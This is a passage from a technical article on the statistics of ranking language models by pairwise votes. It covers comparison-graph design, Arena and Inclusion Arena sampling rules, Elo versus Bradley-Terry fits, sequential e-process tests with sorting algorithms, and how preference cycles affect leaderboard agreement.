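| Neighbours only | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| Up to ten places apart | about 0.19 | about 0.40 |
| One reference output against each of the others | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| All pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second row illustrates Chen's main result about local comparisons. If judges compare only outputs within r places of each other in the ranking, the variance of the estimated score difference between the top and bottom outputs is of order (n/B)(1 + n/r²), apart from logarithmic factors and remainder terms. Once r reaches about √n, which is 10 here, score differences between distant outputs can be estimated nearly as precisely as those between close ones.

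Shah and colleagues classify whole designs in this way. They measure the total squared error of the scores, which cannot grow more slowly than n²/B. Comparing all pairs achieves this rate, and so does comparing every output with one reference output. Sparse networks called *expanders*, in which each output has only a few opponents but no large group is poorly connected to the rest, also achieve it. For a chain, the error grows at least as fast as n³/B in the worst case.

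The same is true of two groups joined by a single pair. Suppose 100 outputs form two groups of 50, and 10,000 votes are spread evenly over all the pairs within each group and one pair that connects the groups. Only about four votes fall on the connecting pair, so the standard error of the estimated difference between the groups is about 1, however well the votes determine the order within each group.

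A chain therefore orders outputs of close rank as well as comparing all pairs does, but only if its links join true neighbours. If the developer links the outputs in random order, two outputs of adjacent rank are about 34 links apart on average. At that distance the standard error is 1.2 instead of 0.2. A local schedule needs an earlier stage, with comparisons between outputs farther apart in rank, to identify which outputs are close.

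Once a method has found the close pairs, comparing them has an advantage that the equal-information calculation leaves out. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, where neighbours' scores differ by about 0.2, a vote on neighbours carries 14 times as much information as a vote on outputs 20 ranks apart. A vote on a random pair from the list of 100 carries 0.044 on average, compared with 0.25 for neighbours, so random pairing would need between five and six times as many votes to order close ranks equally well.

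### Adaptive pairing on leaderboards

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard that collects votes inside two consumer apps, first finds a new model's neighbours in the ranking and then concentrates on comparisons with them. It finds them through *placement matches*, a binary search in which the new model plays a set number of matches at each step against the middle model of the remaining candidates. The search ends when the new model wins about half its matches or fewer than three candidates remain. Unlike the search of Feige and colleagues, it cannot back up after a mistake, but a mistake only gives the model a poor starting score, which later votes can correct.

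After that, *proximity sampling* pairs models whose ratings differ by less than a threshold, giving priority to pairs with few votes. In simulations with 100 models rated between 400 and 1,400, a threshold of about 150 points gave the estimates closest to the true ratings. On this scale, which is the same as Arena's, a model rated 150 points above another wins 70% of the time. If the ratings are evenly spread, 150 points is about 15 places, which satisfies Chen's condition.

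Wang and colleagues also calculated the total variance of the ratings. It was lowest at intermediate thresholds, because a narrow threshold leaves the graph poorly connected and a wide one uses votes on predictable matches. With 10,000 votes, the total was 37% lower than under random pairing, and with a million it was 32% lower.

The size of this gain depends on the spread of the ratings. When ratings span 1,000 points, a vote on a random pair carries about 0.13 of information on average, compared with roughly 0.23 for pairs within 150 points. On Arena in late November 2026, only 37 points separated first place from 18th. A vote between those two models carries 0.247, almost the maximum, so pairing the leading models by score would gain almost nothing.

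Arena's own rule is simpler. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of being selected, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment. In a reply to critics, Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site under its earlier name, presented an algorithm for sampling models efficiently.

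A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. If its opponents have well-established scores and the matches are close, 1,000 votes give a standard error of 11 points, or a 95% interval of about 22 points either way. That interval is wider than the gap between first and 18th place. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 18,500 votes.

Some rating systems keep only the current ratings, not the full record of votes. In the Elo system from chess, each result moves the two ratings by K(S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and K is a fixed step size. Wang and colleagues point out that the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Like a swapping process, Elo never settles. With K = 32 and evenly matched opponents of fixed rating, a model's rating keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 53 points,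 however many votes it receives. A Bradley-Terry fit does not depend on the order of the votes, and it becomes more precise as votes accumulate.

Uneven sampling can also distort the scores if the votes do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal votes on all three pairs, the fit gives all three models the same score. If nobody compares A and C, the fit ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although the true rate is 40%. Arena reweights the votes in its regression and states that its scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Reweighting can correct for rarely compared pairs only if they have at least some votes.

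### A sequential test for each pair

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, the November 2026 Google study that tested quicksort and merge sort on existing votes, uses a series of bets to determine how many votes each pair needs. One account starts with a stake of 1 on model B being better than model A. Each vote for B multiplies the stake by 2ν, and each vote for A multiplies it by 2(1−ν), where ν is a number between one half and one that sets the size of the bet. At ν = 0.8, the two factors are 1.6 and 0.4.

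If B is not better, the stake does not grow on average, and a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A second account holds the opposite bet. The experimenter stops the test when either account reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% tolerance, and picks that account's model as the winner. Statisticians call such a stake an *e-process*. Its main advantage is that the experimenter can check it after every vote without raising the risk of error.

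If B wins a share μ of the votes and the bet matches that share, the stake's logarithm grows on average by

G = μ ln(2μ) + (1−μ) ln(2(1−μ))

per vote, so the test takes about ln(1/α)/G votes. At a 5% tolerance this is 16 votes for a pair that splits 80 to 20, about 150 for 60 to 40, and about 600 for 55 to 45. Gu and Xu's stopping rule needs only 136 for the last pair, but it assumes that the error rate is known. The e-process has to rule out a tie as well as a lead for the other model. In practice the study estimates ν from the earlier votes.

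The 5% guarantee assumes that each new vote is a fresh draw with the same chances, whatever the earlier votes were. Arena's votes may come close to this, but repeated verdicts from a language model that always gives the same answer on a pair of responses do not. At ν = 0.8, seven identical verdicts from such a model raise the stake to 27 and end the test, although the last six add no evidence. The test also cannot detect a bias that the judges share, because it only establishes which model they prefer.

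The method also chooses which question to use for each vote. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, predicts which questions will separate the two models most clearly. The method uses those questions more often and corrects the stakes for the uneven selection, so poor predictions can waste votes but cannot invalidate the test. The benefit was small. The method needed fewer votes than random question selection in 57% to 59% of trials on the three datasets. It identified the correct winner in 92% of tests on LMArena, 86% on PPE and 97% on UltraFeedback. The study attributes the lower figure on PPE to that dataset having fewer than 100 votes for every pair.

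### The sorter and its error budget

Quicksort or merge sort selects which models to compare and receives only the winner of each test. If the algorithm requests the same pair again, it gets the stored verdict. The tolerances of all the pairs it might request add up to at most δ. The study proves that, with probability at least 1−δ, the final ranking is the one the same algorithm would produce if given the true majority winner of every pair. That ranking is not necessarily the best possible, because with cyclic preferences a sorting algorithm can produce a poor order even when every verdict is correct.

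Giving every pair the same tolerance wastes votes on near-ties. The study therefore chooses the tolerances αᵢⱼ to minimise the estimated number of votes, Σ ln(1/αᵢⱼ)/Gᵢⱼ, subject to two limits. One is the total δ. The other weights each tolerance by Δᵢⱼ, the gap between the two models' shares of the vote, because reversing a 51-to-49 pair does little harm. Raising a tolerance saves votes at a rate of 1/(Gᵢⱼαᵢⱼ). At the optimum this saving equals the price of using up the two budgets, which gives

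αᵢⱼ = 1 / [Gᵢⱼ(ξΔᵢⱼ + ζ)],

up to a cap, where ξ and ζ are the prices of the weighted and the total budget.

Suppose an easy pair splits 80 to 20, a hard pair splits 60 to 40, and they share a total tolerance of 10%. At 5% each, they need about 164 votes in total. If only the total budget matters, the rule gives the easy pair 0.9% and the hard pair 9.1%. The easy pair then needs 24 votes instead of 16, but the hard pair needs 119 instead of 149, which lowers the total to about 143. The experiments used 20 pilot votes to estimate G and Δ, and counted them in the total. They capped the tolerance at 99%, where a single vote can settle a pair.

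### Results for 46 models

The largest test used recorded human votes from LMArena on 46 models. The study measured a ranking by its *agreement*, the share of a pair's votes that favour the higher-ranked model, averaged over pairs.

| Method | Agreement | Share of votes used |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50.0% | – |
| Active ranking | 59.8% | 72.9% |
| Merge sort, adaptive tolerances | 60.1% | 9.7% |
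| Quicksort, adaptive tolerances | 61.0% | 9.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 62.6% | 100% |
| Majority winner of every pair | 63.7% | 100% |

The last row is an upper limit, and it may be that no single order can reach it. A random order already scores 50%, so the differences are larger than they look. Adaptive quicksort achieved 87% of Bradley-Terry's improvement over a random order. With a constant 5% tolerance, it achieved 94% using 15.0% of the votes.

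Much of the saving comes from the sorting algorithm itself. Quicksort compares, on average, only about 230 of the 1,035 pairs among 46 models. If the votes were spread evenly across pairs, using every vote on those 230 would take 22% of the total. Stopping early reduces this to 15.0%, and the adaptive tolerances reduce it to 9.7%.

*Active ranking*, published by Heckel and co-authors in 2019, keeps a running win rate for each model and stops when the confidence intervals no longer overlap. It does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula. On UltraFeedback it did much worse than adaptive quicksort, reaching 65.4% agreement with 64.8% of the votes, while adaptive quicksort reached 74.7% with 6.8%. Active ranking needs many votes because models of adjacent rank often have almost the same overall win rate. Its low agreement is harder to explain, since ranking by wins should give nearly the same order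 as Bradley-Terry when the votes are evenly spread.

The comparison lacks an important baseline, a Bradley-Terry fit to a small random sample of the votes. The dataset has about 140,000 votes, so a tenth of them is at most 14,000. If these were spread evenly over the 46 models, the resistance formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 for each difference in score. Most of the pairs that the fit put in the wrong order would then be nearly even, so these errors would lower agreement by only a few tenths of a percentage point, by a rough calculation. A simple fit to random votes might therefore do better than adaptive quicksort with the same number of votes. Quicksort reduces all the votes on a pair to one verdict, whereas the fit also uses their margin and combines evidence from different pairs.

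### Judging a ranking when preferences form cycles

Agreement can be measured without a true order, so the study can use it even when the majorities contradict one another. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes, the order A, B, C agrees with 60%, 60% and 40% of the votes on the three pairs, or 53.3% on average. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B do equally well, and no order reaches the upper limit of 60%.

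The study found many contradictory majorities among the LMArena and PPE models and few on UltraFeedback. Some are probably noise. An average pair of the 46 LMArena models has at most 135 votes, and if the true split is 52 to 48, the majority of 135 votes favours the wrong model about 32% of the time. Wang and colleagues found signs of cycles in Arena's data with another method. They gave each model two numbers, u and v, and made the chance that i beats j depend on uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. If every v is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, while varied values of v allow cycles. The values of v varied more in Arena's votes than in *Inclusion Arena*'s.

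Finding the order with the highest agreement is the same kind of problem as finding the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, which is NP-hard in general. The study searched all 3.6 million orders of the top ten models in each dataset, but 46 models have about 5 × 10⁵⁷ orders. Bradley-Terry avoids the search by maximising a different quantity, and it can disagree with the majorities even when they form no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%. The order A, B, C matches every majority and has the highest possible agreement, 64.0%. But with equal votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry ranks by total wins. B wins 69.5% of its comparisons and A wins 51%, so the Bradley-Terry order is B, A, C, which has 63.3% agreement. The first order is better for a leaderboard meant to show the winner of each head-to-head vote, and the second is better for one meant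 to show which model is most likely to beat a random opponent.
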